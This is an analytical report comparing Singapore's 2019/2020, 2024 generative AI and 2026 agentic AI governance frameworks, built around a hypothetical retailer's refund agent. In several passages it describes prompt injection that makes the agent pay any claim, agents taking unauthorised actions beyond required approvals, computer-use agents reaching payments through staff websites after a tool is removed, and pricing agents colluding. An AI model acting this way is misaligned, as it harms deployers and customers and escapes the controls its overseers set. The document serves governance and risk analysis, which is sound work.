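# How Singapore's 2026 agentic AI framework extends its earlier Model AI Governance Frameworks

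## The three frameworks and the bodies behind them

On 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, Josephine Teo, announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions on a user's behalf, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. It covers how to judge an agent's risks, limit what the agent can do, and keep people answerable for it. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, as Conventus Law points out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026). The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) called the framework the first in the world to guide enterprises comprehensively in deploying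 agents responsibly in its launch press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Singapore published a general framework for responsible AI in 2019 (the 2019 edition) and replaced it with a second edition in 2020 (the 2020 framework). In 2024 it published a framework for AI that produces text and images (the generative AI framework). In January 2026 it published the agentic framework, which now has two versions.

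### What an AI agent is

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is no generally agreed definition of an agent, so it describes some features that agents commonly share. They plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The framework covers only agents that run on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and excludes the much older software agents that follow fixed rules.

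Take an online retailer whose customer service agent can read orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. A plain chatbot could answer with the refund policy, and an employee would have to do the rest. The agent can finish the job:

1. The language model takes in her message together with the retailer's standing instructions, and produces a plan: find the order, check it against the refund policy, pay, confirm.
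2. It calls a tool, meaning that it sends a request to another piece of software, and the order record comes back.
3. It compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit in its instructions.
4. It calls a payment tool, which returns S$60 to her card, and then emails her a confirmation.

If the order search returns no results, the model can revise the plan and prompt her for the order number. The case can be handled without any employee seeing it.

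IMDA lists the components of such an agent as the model, instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, and protocols, which are standard formats for exchanging information with tools and other agents. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) expands the list to include controls (limits on access, automatic guardrails and human approvals), as well as logging and monitoring.

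Two properties determine how much the agent can do. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. Its autonomy is how freely it can choose its own way to the goal, which depends on how tightly its instructions constrain it and how often a person intervenes. The retailer can adjust them separately. Removing the payment tool shrinks the action-space, so the agent can only look up orders. Keeping the tool but requiring an employee to approve every refund above S$100 reduces the agent's autonomy without changing its action-space. An agent that can refund any sum with approval has a larger action-space but less autonomy than one that can issue only S$20 refunds unsupervised.

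The payment tool also makes mistakes expensive. If the agent misreads an order, the retailer can lose money, whereas a chatbot that misstates the refund policy leaves only a wrong sentence to correct. A dishonest customer might also use prompt injection, which means writing a message designed to override the agent's instructions, to make it issue a payment. IMDA describes the underlying risks as familiar ones, inherited from ordinary software and language models, that show up differently once a system can act. Version 1.5 also includes a refund example, in which a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent blocks refunds above a threshold to protect revenue. IMDA uses the example to show how two agents with different goals can conflict.

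### The bodies behind the texts

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that develops and regulates Singapore's digital and media industries, produced the agentic framework. IMDA is under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), whose minister announced the framework at Davos. Older documents use an earlier name for the ministry. For example, *Singapore expands its AI governance approach to include generative AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, places IMDA under the Ministry of Communications.

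The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which administers Singapore's data protection law, issued the earliest texts, the 2019 edition and the 2020 framework. It took advice from a council of eleven people, including company leaders and consumer advocates, according to IMDA's factsheet *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020).

Authorship has moved from PDPC, a data protection regulator, to IMDA, a digital development agency, but in law the two are one body with two functions. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) notes that section 5 of the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 designates IMDA as the PDPC. The 2020 factsheet already presented AI governance as their joint approach.

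Still, the change of name came with a change of emphasis. In 2020 the PDPC wanted its framework to build confidence in AI among the people it affects, and to help organisations show that their practices met accepted standards of data management and protection. Its examples of those standards were the 2012 Act and the privacy principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2026 IMDA said organisations could adopt agents "with greater confidence" if they managed the risks properly. It listed data breaches as one of five kinds of harm, alongside erroneous, unauthorised and unfair actions and disruption to connected systems. Privacy, once part of the framework's purpose, is now an item on its list of risks. That change probably owes at least as much to what agents do as to which body wrote the framework.

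Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) describes the remaining institution, the AI Verify Foundation, as a not-for-profit subsidiary wholly owned by IMDA. The foundation shares its name with AI Verify, a testing toolkit that IMDA and the PDPC launched in 2022 so that companies could check their AI systems against internationally recognised principles, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The foundation and IMDA wrote the generative AI framework together. Every text in the series therefore comes from IMDA, acting as the data protection commission, with its subsidiary, or under its own name, so disagreement between agencies is unlikely to explain differences between the texts.

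### The texts from 2019 to 2026

The PDPC released the 2019 edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* at Davos on 23 January 2019. The document was issued for consultation, runs to about 48 pages and adapts a discussion paper that the commission issued in June 2018. It is intended for organisations that deploy AI "at scale", and it expressly excludes companies that merely update off-the-shelf software that contains some AI.

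The 2020 framework followed on 21 January, again at Davos and for the same audience. At about 68 pages, it is the longest of the series, partly because PDPC added industry examples to each section. A self-assessment guide and a separate collection of use cases came out with it. The framework deals mostly with machine learning that predicts, recommends or classifies, as when a bank processes loan applications or screens transactions for fraud. Singapore's later texts call this "traditional AI".

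The next framework came four years later. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA released a draft on 16 January 2024 and took comments until 15 March, according to the foundation's web page for the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*. Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat launched the final version on 30 May at a technology conference in Singapore, The Nation reported in *S’pore launches new governance framework for generative AI*.

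AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has about 34 pages and covers nine "dimensions", from accountability to AI for the public good. It is written for policymakers, industry, researchers and the general public, a far wider readership than that of the earlier texts. So it includes proposals that a retailer looking for instructions could not act on, such as more flexible liability laws and further study of no-fault insurance for people harmed by AI.

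Version 1.0 of the agentic framework, published on 22 January 2026, is the shortest text at 27 numbered pages. IMDA again addresses individual organisations, in this case those that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Version 1.5 appeared on 20 May 2026, was updated on 5 June, and has 53 pages. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same four core dimensions and reports that IMDA added industry feedback, new best practices and case studies. The case studies account for much of the added length.

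Version 1.5 is unlikely to be the last. On 7 October 2026, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, had said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents. A week later, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) linked the kit to reports of agents acting in unintended ways.

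Both MDDI and IMDA single out the 2020 framework as the text the agentic framework builds on, even though the generative AI framework is more recent and the agents covered run on generative models. This may be because the 2020 and agentic frameworks are both written for one organisation deciding how to use a system, whereas the generative AI framework is written for a whole industry and its regulators. In 2024, however, the AI Verify Foundation wrote that the generative AI framework had incorporated the 2020 practices into one of its nine dimensions and expanded them there, so it is somewhat awkward that IMDA was treating the 2020 framework as a separate foundation by 2026.

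### Two lists of four

The 2020 framework starts from two guiding principles. Organisations that use AI to make decisions should ensure that the process is explainable, transparent and fair, and AI solutions should be human-centric, which means that human well-being and safety come first in their design and use. The PDPC admitted that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are out of reach and asked organisations to get as close as they can. It then set out its practical advice in four areas:

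- internal governance structures and measures, meaning who in the organisation answers for AI and how it manages the risks;
- determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making;
- operations management, which covers data and the building, choice and upkeep of models;
- stakeholder interaction and communication.

IMDA states that existing principles, such as transparency, accountability and fairness, still apply to agents but need to be translated into practice for them. The agentic framework adds no new principles and instead sets out how to apply the existing ones in four dimensions, which the table compares with the closest material from 2020.

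| Agentic framework (2026) | Nearest area in the 2020 framework | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | The risk assessment within "level of human involvement", plus risk management from "internal governance" | Loose: weighing risk carries over, but limits on tools and permissions have no area of their own in 2020 |
| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Roles from "internal governance", plus "level of human involvement" | Close in aim, though it merges parts of two areas |
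| Implement technical controls and processes | Operations management | Close in its place in a system's life; looser in content, since the 2020 area centres on data and models |
| Enable end-user responsibility | Stakeholder interaction and communication | Close on informing users; loose on training them and on their own responsibilities |

Both lists have four items, mostly by coincidence. They differ most in the top row. In 2020 the PDPC treated risk assessment as part of the area on human involvement. An organisation would decide which risks it could accept and, from that, how closely a person should be involved in the decision. IMDA has made risk a separate dimension and put it ahead of human oversight, with limits on the agent's reach as an early remedy. Under the 2020 framework, the retailer would mainly have asked whether an employee should approve a refund. Now it should ask before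 that whether the agent needs a refund tool at all, and for what sums.

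## From decisions to content to actions: what each framework governs

The 2020 framework governs decisions. PDPC defined AI broadly as technologies that simulate human traits such as reasoning, perception and planning, and that may produce a prediction, recommendation or classification. It called its guidance "algorithm-agnostic" and "technology-agnostic", but added that it applies mainly to machine learning models, which learn from data, and less to systems that only follow a decision tree. The framework's risk matrix weighs the probability and severity of harm from an organisation's decision about a person or another organisation, whether the AI advises a human who decides or decides alone.

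The generative AI framework governs models and what they produce. The AI Verify Foundation defined generative AI as models that learn the patterns in their training data and can generate text, images or other media. It saw some old risks growing worse, such as bias, misuse and lack of explainability, and listed new ones: hallucination (fluent but false output), copyright infringement, and value alignment, the problem of keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values.

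The agentic framework governs actions. IMDA distinguishes agents from generative AI by their ability to act, adapt to new information and interact with other systems, and it defines the harms it lists by what an agent does or causes.

The order of the three frameworks only loosely matches the order in which the technology developed. In his foreword to the 2020 framework, the minister S Iswaran already cited GPT-2, an early text generator, and Dactyl, a robotic hand that learned to grasp household objects. The framework's guidance, however, had no section on systems that generate text or take actions.

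### One retailer, three systems

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent also sells on instalments and runs an ordinary chatbot.

A customer applies to pay for a S$900 refrigerator over twelve months, and a credit-scoring model, which only produces a score, rates her as a poor risk. Under the 2020 framework, the retailer considers how likely a wrong refusal is, how much it would hurt her, whether an employee should confirm a refusal, and whether anyone could explain it to her.

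Another customer asks the chatbot how long he has to return a toaster. It answers 60 days, when the policy allows 30. The harm comes from false content that he may rely on. The generative AI framework mentions remedies the retailer could use, such as connecting the chatbot to the policy document or filtering its output. Much of the rest of the framework concerns the company that built the model, which would have to test it and disclose its known limits.

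The refund agent can make the same mistake about the 30-day limit and then pay the refund, so the retailer now has to ask which accounts the agent can reach, whether a payment can be recalled, and how many refunds could go out before anyone noticed.

The boundaries between the frameworks are less clear than these three cases suggest. PDPC's examples include an airline whose model forecasts demand and passes the result to another program, which sets the flight schedule with no human in the loop. PDPC also mentions high-speed trading and driverless vehicles. All of these systems act, but the airline's designers fixed the sequence in advance (forecast, then schedule), whereas an agent chooses which tool to call next. The refund agent also makes a decision about a person when it judges whether her claim is honest, and it produces content when it emails her. The three frameworks are therefore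 better understood as covering three aspects of a system than three kinds of product. If the agent turns down a claim, the 2020 principle that decisions should be explainable still matters to the customer.

### What the 2020 framework left out

The PDPC excluded companies that only update off-the-shelf software, as well as catastrophic failure from a cyber-attack on an organisation that depends heavily on AI. It left legal liability, intellectual property and the effects of AI on society to separate study, giving employment, competition and unequal access to AI as examples of those effects.

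IMDA has reversed the PDPC's exclusion of off-the-shelf software. The agentic framework is for organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them, and version 1.5 added reliance on an outside provider to its risk factors. In one of its case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD uses business software with agents built in by the vendors, which is almost exactly the kind of product the PDPC left out. By default, MSD confines each agent to its vendor's own system, because its behaviour across several systems may not have been thoroughly tested. A new AI feature in purchased software might have sorted or recommended things in 2020, whereas now it might move a company's data.

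Risk assessment now routinely covers cyber-attacks. IMDA tells organisations to work out how an attacker could compromise an agent, and to consider shutting agents down and switching to fallback solutions after a "catastrophic agentic malfunction or compromise". Version 1.5 adds a warning that employees may no longer know how to carry out critical processes by hand when the agents fail. This warning comes close to addressing the case of heavily dependent organisations, which the PDPC had set aside, although the advice on fallback is very brief.

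The 2026 framework takes up employment again, but more narrowly. IMDA notes that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks through which new staff usually learn a job, and it advises employers to identify core skills and keep training people in them. It treats this as a problem of lost "tradecraft" and business continuity, and gives no guidance on job losses or pay.

The agentic framework still does not cover legal liability. IMDA tells deployers to settle obligations with suppliers by contract and suggests human approval for actions that may trigger liability, but it does not address who would legally owe the customer compensation. The framework also omits intellectual property and unequal access, both of which the generative AI framework covers. Version 1.5 briefly mentions competition in a passage on pricing agents, and IMDA thanks the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore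 among other agencies.

IMDA has mostly taken up the previously excluded subjects where the harm falls on the deployer, such as insecure systems, opaque purchases and staff who have lost their skills. The agentic framework covers harm to other people less thoroughly. This is understandable in a guide for deployers, but writing for a narrower readership has also narrowed what the framework covers.

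### The nine dimensions of 2024

The generative AI framework has the widest scope of the three. The table lists its nine dimensions alongside the closest material in the agentic framework.

| Dimension in 2024 | What it proposes | Counterpart in the agentic framework |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Responsibility according to control, with insurance and law reform as safety nets | Yes, for roles and contracts; nothing on insurance or law reform |
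| Data | Clear rules on personal data and copyright in training; better datasets | Slight: it protects data an agent can reach, with no guidance on training rights |
| Trusted development and deployment | Baseline safety practices, standard disclosures, evaluation | Yes, though disclosure runs only to deployers and users |
| Incident reporting | Channels for reporting flaws; notice to the public and governments | Half: logs, alerts and escalation inside the organisation |
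| Testing and assurance | Independent testers, common standards, accreditation | Partial: detailed advice on testing, mainly by the deployer |
| Security | Security at every stage of design, and new tools against attacks on models | Yes, in much more detail |
| Content provenance | Watermarks and cryptographic records of origin | None, though agent identity does a similar job |
| Safety and alignment research | More investment and international cooperation | None |
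| AI for public good | Access, public services, workforce training, sustainability | Slight: training that preserves employees' skills |

Incident reporting is probably the most serious loss. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation borrowed its approach from cybersecurity, where an outside researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the software's owner, who typically has 90 days to fix and publish it. A public catalogue of known flaws lets everyone else check whether they are exposed. After a severe incident, the organisation might also notify the public and the government. As a reference point, the foundation cited the European Union's AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report serious incidents.

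IMDA asks organisations to log each step an agent takes, set up alerts that halt it, give dissatisfied users a human contact, and keep audit trails that nobody can delete. But the information from these measures all stays with the organisation and its suppliers. If a customer finds a sentence that makes the refund agent pay out on any claim, the same sentence may well work on other shops' agents that run on the same model. The retailer could fix its own agent without warning anyone else and still comply fully with the agentic framework.

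Content provenance has almost disappeared. Version 1.5 mentions C2PA, the main technical standard for it, only once, in a description of a product sold by one of the case-study companies. For actions, IMDA recommends something similar, a unique identity for every agent that other systems can verify cryptographically and that is tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. This identity helps to establish who issued a refund, much as a watermark helps to establish where a picture came from, though IMDA does not draw the comparison. It mainly benefits the deployer and the systems its agent deals with, while the customer gets a notice that she is dealing with an agent.

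The omission of alignment research is easier to defend, since a retailer cannot do it, but it shows how quickly expectations changed. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation wanted researchers to test models for emergent and potentially dangerous abilities, and its two examples were autonomous replication and "long horizon planning". Less than two years later, IMDA included planning over several steps in its description of an ordinary business product. A four-step refund is much simpler than the planning that worried the foundation, but it uses the same ability at a smaller scale. IMDA responds by putting limits around the model, whereas the foundation also hoped for progress on the model itself.

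On the public good, the foundation had asked governments and industry to widen access to AI, improve public services, retrain workers and track AI's carbon footprint. Only worker training clearly carries over to the 2026 framework. The foundation wanted people to share in the benefits of AI, while IMDA wants employees who can still supervise an agent or do its work when it fails.

### Parent or parallel branch

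IMDA presents both versions of the agentic framework as building on "our previous model governance frameworks", but names only the 2020 framework in the body text. Neither version names the generative AI framework anywhere, even in version 1.5's two-page reading list, which includes a guide to AI transparency by Zendesk, a customer service software company. Version 1.0 invites case studies and refers readers to the 2020 framework for examples. The earlier guidance on generative AI that IMDA does cite is the starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

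Law firms' summaries nevertheless presented the three frameworks as a continuous series. Clyde & Co's *Singapore’s Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) described the 2024 text as building on the earlier framework. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) described the agentic framework as building on instruments for traditional and generative AI. Stephenson Harwood's background to the launch also listed the 2024 text among the existing frameworks.

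There is some basis for seeing the three frameworks as a direct progression. The agents covered by the 2026 framework run on generative models, so they are also prone to hallucination and prompt injection. The AI Verify Foundation noted in 2024 that attackers can hide instructions in ordinary language, which conventional security filters handle badly, and this problem is central to securing agents. If the 2024 framework did absorb the 2020 practices, as the foundation maintained, anything built on those practices would be related to both earlier frameworks.

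But the 2024 and 2026 frameworks were written for different readers. Human Resources Online's *9 features to look forward to in Singapore's upcoming framework* reported that the 2024 draft offered practical suggestions for model developers and policymakers, a readership that does not include deployers. Of the four 2024 dimensions with a substantial counterpart in 2026, accountability and trusted development also build on the 2020 framework, which already advised organisations to allocate roles and monitor their models. IMDA refers readers to the starter kit for testing and to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore for security. It is hard to find a recommendation in the agentic framework that could only have come from the 2024 text.

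The generative AI and agentic frameworks therefore look like parallel extensions of the 2020 framework. The generative AI framework addresses the people who build and regulate models, while the agentic framework, like the 2020 one, addresses the organisations that use them. The agentic framework keeps some of the generative AI framework's risk terms but not its policy programme.

As a result, a retailer that follows IMDA's references back from the agentic framework reaches a text from 2020, before most businesses had used a generative model. It will not find the material on reporting incidents to outsiders or on the origin of content, even though its agent is a generative system that writes to customers every day. IMDA could fix this by adding a reference to that material in the next version.

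### What an agent can reach and what it can choose

Like simpler applications, agents have a model, instructions and memory. Planning, tools and protocols allow them to do more. The best-known protocols are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects them to each other. In version 1.5, IMDA added newer commerce protocols that let an agent shop or pay. The first version treated controls, logging and monitoring only as measures to put around an agent, while version 1.5 includes them in the description of the agent itself.

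An agent's action-space depends on which systems its tools can reach and whether it can change what it finds there or only read it. Some tools run in a sandbox, which keeps them from affecting anything outside it. Others reach the organisation's internal systems or external services. The retailer's agent reads order records, which is fairly safe, but it also writes to a payment system, which is risky.

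Version 1.0 defined the action-space as the range of actions an agent is "permitted to take", which IMDA changed in version 1.5 to the range of actions the agent "can take". The new wording is better for assessing risk because it includes actions that are forbidden but still possible. Suppose the retailer instructs its agent to ask before refunding more than S$100, but the payment tool accepts any amount. The agent could still refund S$500 without asking, and under the earlier definition the retailer might overlook that risk because the refund would fall outside the action-space.

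Neither definition fits computer-use agents well. Their main tool is a computer with a browser, so they can click, scroll and type wherever a person could, and a list of their tools reveals very little about what they can do. Even if the retailer removed the refund tool, such an agent could still issue refunds through the staff website while logged in there. IMDA recognises that these agents have a much larger reach, and the permissions on their accounts matter far more than the number of tools they have.

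Autonomy depends partly on human involvement, for which IMDA gives four levels, adapted from work published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

- the agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action;
- the two work together, with approval at significant steps;
- the agent works alone except at critical steps or failures;
- the agent needs no approval, and a person may audit its work afterwards.

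IMDA uses a software engineering agent to show how the two properties combine. At one corner of its diagram, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them. At the opposite corner, it browses the web, writes code, tests it and releases it to users by itself. In between, one agent can read everything freely but change nothing, and another can change files and browse the web but needs permission at each step or must follow a fixed procedure.

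Version 1.5 drops one part of autonomy from the definition. Version 1.0 referred to an agent's freedom to decide "when and how to act", but version 1.5 refers only to how. Companies treat whether an agent can start work unprompted as a separate question from how it does the work. OCBC, a Singapore bank, lists "no self-initiation of actions" among the limits on the agents that help draft memos on where its private clients' wealth came from. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its functions. An agent that starts work unprompted at three in the morning is harder to supervise than one that waits for a customer to write, even if both have the same tools and instructions.

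### Five harmful outcomes

IMDA lists five ways in which an agent's malfunction can do damage.

- Erroneous actions are simply wrong, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date or producing flawed code.
- Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope, such as going ahead without an approval that company policy requires.
- Biased or unfair actions lead to unfair outcomes, for instance in hiring, choosing suppliers or paying out grants.
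- Data breaches expose or alter sensitive data, either because an attacker exploits the agent or because the agent fails to recognise that the data is sensitive.
- Disruption to connected systems includes deleting a live codebase or flooding another service with requests.

The categories overlap because they classify actions by different criteria. "Unauthorised" describes whether the agent had permission, while "erroneous" describes whether it got the answer right. If the refund agent pays S$150 to a customer who deserves it, without the approval that the retailer requires above S$100, the action is unauthorised but correct. The retailer should take the failure seriously even though nobody lost money, because it would also let through an incorrect S$150 refund.

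All five also involve a malfunction. They don't obviously cover an agent that works as its deployer wishes but harms someone else, for example by wearing customers down until they give up on valid claims. A deployer using the 2020 framework's matrix would at least be prompted to consider this harm, because the matrix starts from harm to the individual.

### Several agents at once

Many systems divide work among several agents. The agents may operate in sequence, each passing its output to the next. A supervising agent may call on specialists, or agents in a "swarm" may work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as needed. This can make a system safer, because each agent needs fewer tools. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one "all-powerful" agent. But agents that cooperate have to share context and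 memory, so sensitive data reaches more of them, and their interactions can cause failures that no agent would cause alone.

Version 1.0 gave only two examples of system-level risk. A made-up inventory figure could pass from one agent to the next until the company ordered far too much, and factory agents could interact unpredictably and create bottlenecks. Early critics thought this coverage was thin. Eleven days after the launch, Chmura (2026) objected in *Agentic AI* that the framework left open questions about systemic risks beyond single organisations.

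Version 1.5 goes further. It begins with speed, since agents may do harm before any overseer can react, and with mistakes that grow as they pass from step to step. It then adds several problems specific to groups of agents:

- Agent sprawl means that agents multiply across an organisation without central management, until old and new ones no longer work together and nobody is sure where some of them came from.
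- Miscoordination occurs when agents on the same task interpret the user's intention differently and work towards different goals.
- Conflict occurs when agents have incompatible goals, as with the two refund agents described earlier.
- Collusion occurs when agents behave as if they were coordinating, though nobody told them to. Pricing agents at rival companies might watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones.

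IMDA also warns of emergent behaviour that tests of each agent alone would not predict, because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, if each agent can respond to a situation in three ways, two agents have nine joint outcomes and six have 729.

Collusion is the hardest of these for the framework to handle. A pricing agent that learns to match a rival's higher price makes no error, exceeds no permission, leaks nothing, disrupts no system and treats all customers alike. It therefore fits none of the five harmful outcomes, even though every customer in the market pays more. The controls that IMDA suggests for interacting agents, such as structured messages and limits on shared memory, depend on one organisation running all of them. A retailer cannot impose them on a competitor's agent. Its own monitoring might reveal that prices were rising,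 but it would be profiting from the rise and would have little reason to object. Version 1.5 thus answers part of Chmura's criticism by naming a risk that extends beyond a single organisation, but it offers no remedy that one organisation could apply alone.

### How familiar the risks are

IMDA describes the risks "themselves" as "familiar" because agents inherit them from existing technology. Ordinary software has weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips a database command into an input field, and language models are prone to hallucination, bias, data leakage and prompt injection. But Baker McKenzie called the risks "novel", MDDI wrote of "potential new risks", and IMDA itself wrote in its executive summary that agents bring "new risks". The contradiction is partly a matter of wording, since "risk" can mean the cause of a failure or its result. Hallucination, for example,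 is an old cause that can have a new result when an agent makes an unwanted payment.

For a single agent, IMDA's view is mostly right. An agent that hallucinates can make a plan that cannot achieve the task, call a tool that does not exist, or give the right tool the wrong input. Data leakage also takes a new form. When Google and several Singapore agencies tested computer-use agents on applications for social assistance, the agent often included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it judged them relevant and sometimes because it assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. Language models are known to over-share, but here the agent was entering the details into an application on someone's behalf.

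Familiar causes of error can produce many more failures in an agent than in a chatbot. Suppose a model gets 98% of individual steps right. As a chatbot, it gives one bad answer in fifty, which many shops would accept. If an agent using the same model needs ten such steps in a row, and nothing catches mistakes along the way, about 18% of its tasks fail, including some that involve moving money.

Unauthorised action is harder to explain as a risk inherited from earlier systems. A chatbot without tools has no authority to exceed, and a conventional program skips an approval step only if a programmer left a gap. The nearest precedent is an employee who skips a required step. IMDA accordingly wants to extend to agents the identities and access rights that organisations already use to keep track of people.

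The risks between agents also have precedents outside the two sources that IMDA names. Economists had studied collusion among pricing algorithms before language models could set prices, as version 1.5 acknowledges, and departments with opposing targets have always obstructed each other. PDPC described a related risk in the 2020 framework, warning that if enough investors followed the same stock-recommendation algorithm, they might move as a herd and make the market more volatile. Few of the listed risks are new, but many are unfamiliar to the people who secure software and test chatbots. For a single refund agent, these people can start from the risks they already track, but their existing lists will help much less once that agent bargains with agents from other companies. IMDA says that researchers are still studying how far such risks differ in kind.

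## Assessing risk and limiting what an agent can do

The 2020 and 2026 frameworks both define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Under the 2020 framework, the deployer estimated how a decision might hurt the person it was about, and used that estimate to decide how closely a human should be involved. Under the 2026 agentic framework, the deployer instead examines the agent's tools, data and instructions, and may remove some of them in response.

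### The 2020 matrix

PDPC asked organisations to start with their commercial reason for using AI, such as cutting costs or making decisions more consistent, and weigh it against the risks. To assess those risks, it offered a four-cell matrix that rates the probability and severity of harm as low or high. It left each organisation to define "harm", because a wrong diagnosis at a hospital is very different from a poor recommendation at a clothing shop.

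In PDPC's worked example, an online shop wants to recommend food products automatically, based on what customers have browsed and bought. The severity of harm from a bad recommendation is low because the customer still decides whether to buy. PDPC therefore concludes that no human needs to oversee the recommendations, whether bad ones are common or rare. It calls this a simple illustration and suggests trying the method on harder cases. It does not assign a level of oversight to each combination of probability and severity, so a deployer whose system could do severe but unlikely harm has to decide for itself how much oversight to use.

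The second edition added three more considerations in a footnote: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible (and whether the person can obtain recourse), and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. Feasibility fits oddly with the others because it concerns the remedy rather than the harm. In high-speed trading, for example, a deployer might conclude from the matrix that a human should be involved, even though the footnote treats humans as too slow. PDPC resolved this conflict only for safety-critical systems, where a person should be able to take control or, failing that, the system should be able to shut down safely.

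### The factors of 2026

IMDA breaks impact and likelihood down into factors that a deployer can mostly assess from the agent's design. For example, the retailer can check whether its refund agent has a payment tool, even though it cannot know in advance how often the agent will pay a false claim. The table applies the factors to that agent, assuming that the retailer built it in-house, that it can refund any sum without approval, and that it has no web access. IMDA provides no scale, weights or pass mark, so the ratings are illustrative.

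| Factor | The refund agent | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact:* domain and tolerance of error | Pays out money | High |
| *Impact:* access to sensitive data | Reads names, addresses and orders | Medium |
| *Impact:* access to external systems | Sends requests to a payment company and emails to customers | Medium |
| *Impact:* scope of actions | Few tools, but one of them moves money | High |
| *Impact:* reversibility | A refund is hard to recover and an email impossible to recall | High |
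| *Likelihood:* autonomy | Follows a refund policy, but judges claims itself | Medium |
| *Likelihood:* task complexity | Few steps, one of which takes judgement | Medium |
| *Likelihood:* exposure to external systems | Reads messages from strangers | Medium to high |
| *Likelihood:* agent provided or operated by an external party (new in version 1.5) | Built in-house | Low |
| *Likelihood:* system complexity (new in version 1.5) | One agent working alone | Low |

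The framework lists access to external systems as a factor in both the impact and the likelihood of a failure. An agent with this access can leak data to other systems or flood them with requests, which raises the impact. It can also take in hostile text from them, which makes a failure more likely.

Version 1.5 also expanded some of the older factors. Deployers should now consider how many business processes depend on the agent, whether its memory keeps sensitive data from one session to the next, and whether an action triggers further obligations, as a sale or contract does. They should also weigh the risk against the benefits, and Version 1.5 warns that some tasks suit a fixed, rule-based workflow better than an agent. In 2020, PDPC similarly advised organisations to consider alternatives to AI if the cost of using it ethically exceeded the benefit.

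### Where the two methods disagree

The refund agent can refuse a valid claim or pay a false one. Refusing the customer with the cracked kettle costs her S$60, which she can probably get back by complaining. Paying a false claim costs the retailer money but leaves the customer better off. The 2020 matrix measures harm to the person the decision affects, so a false payment barely counts. PDPC mentioned other risks, such as damage to a company's reputation, but left them out of the matrix. The agent therefore falls in a low-severity cell, next to the food recommendations, where the suggested approach is to let it run without a human.

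The 2026 factors lead to the opposite conclusion. Three of the five impact ratings are high, all because of the payment tool, so a sensible retailer would restrict that tool before letting customers use the agent.

Most of this gap arises because the two methods differ in whose losses they count, and this can also lead the newer method to understate a risk. For example, the agent might tend to refuse valid claims from customers who write poor English. A refusal changes no record and moves no money, so it would be rated low risk on scope and reversibility. The retailer might catch the problem under "tolerance of error", but only if it already counts wrongful refusals as errors. For IMDA, reversibility means undoing a change to data or systems, whereas PDPC also asked whether the affected person could obtain recourse. The agentic framework lists unfair actions among its harmful outcomes, but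 its risk factors do little to help a deployer find them. A retailer that completed both assessments would learn more than one that used only the newer method.

### Changing one thing at a time

If the retailer removes the payment tool, the agent can only read orders and recommend a refund to an employee, so the ratings for scope and reversibility fall sharply. The rating for sensitive data does not change, because the agent still reads customers' addresses and could still email one customer's details to another. IMDA illustrates the scope factor with an agent that can only read a database and therefore cannot affect it, but an agent that can also send messages can leak the data it reads. On the 2020 matrix, the harm to a customer who is wrongly refused a refund stays the same, though an employee may now prevent it.

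Suppose the retailer restores the tool, but the payment software now caps each refund at S$100. A dishonest customer finds a sentence that makes the agent pay any claim, and overnight he uses it on 200 orders for S$900 refrigerators. The cap reduces the retailer's loss from S$180,000 to S$20,000, and adding a daily limit of S$2,000 would reduce it to at most S$2,000.

The cap doesn't clearly fit anywhere in IMDA's list. "Scope of actions" covers whether an agent can read or write and how many kinds of action it can take, but not how large the actions are or how often the agent can repeat them. Version 1.5 warns about speed and volume in its discussion of systemic risks, but doesn't make either a factor. A retailer that filled in the table mechanically could therefore rate the agent the same before and after a change that cut its worst loss by almost 99%.

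Access to the open web, however, raises the ratings for both the likelihood and the impact of harm. If the refund agent gets a browser to check couriers' tracking pages, it can leak customer data and pick up hostile instructions. If the browser doubled both the chance of a successful attack and the loss from one, the expected loss would quadruple. IMDA contrasts the web with an internal knowledge base that trusted staff maintain. Even without a browser, the refund agent falls somewhere between the two, since every customer's message is text from a stranger. On the 2020 matrix, adding the browser would not change the agent's rating unless someone thought to re-estimate the probability of harm.

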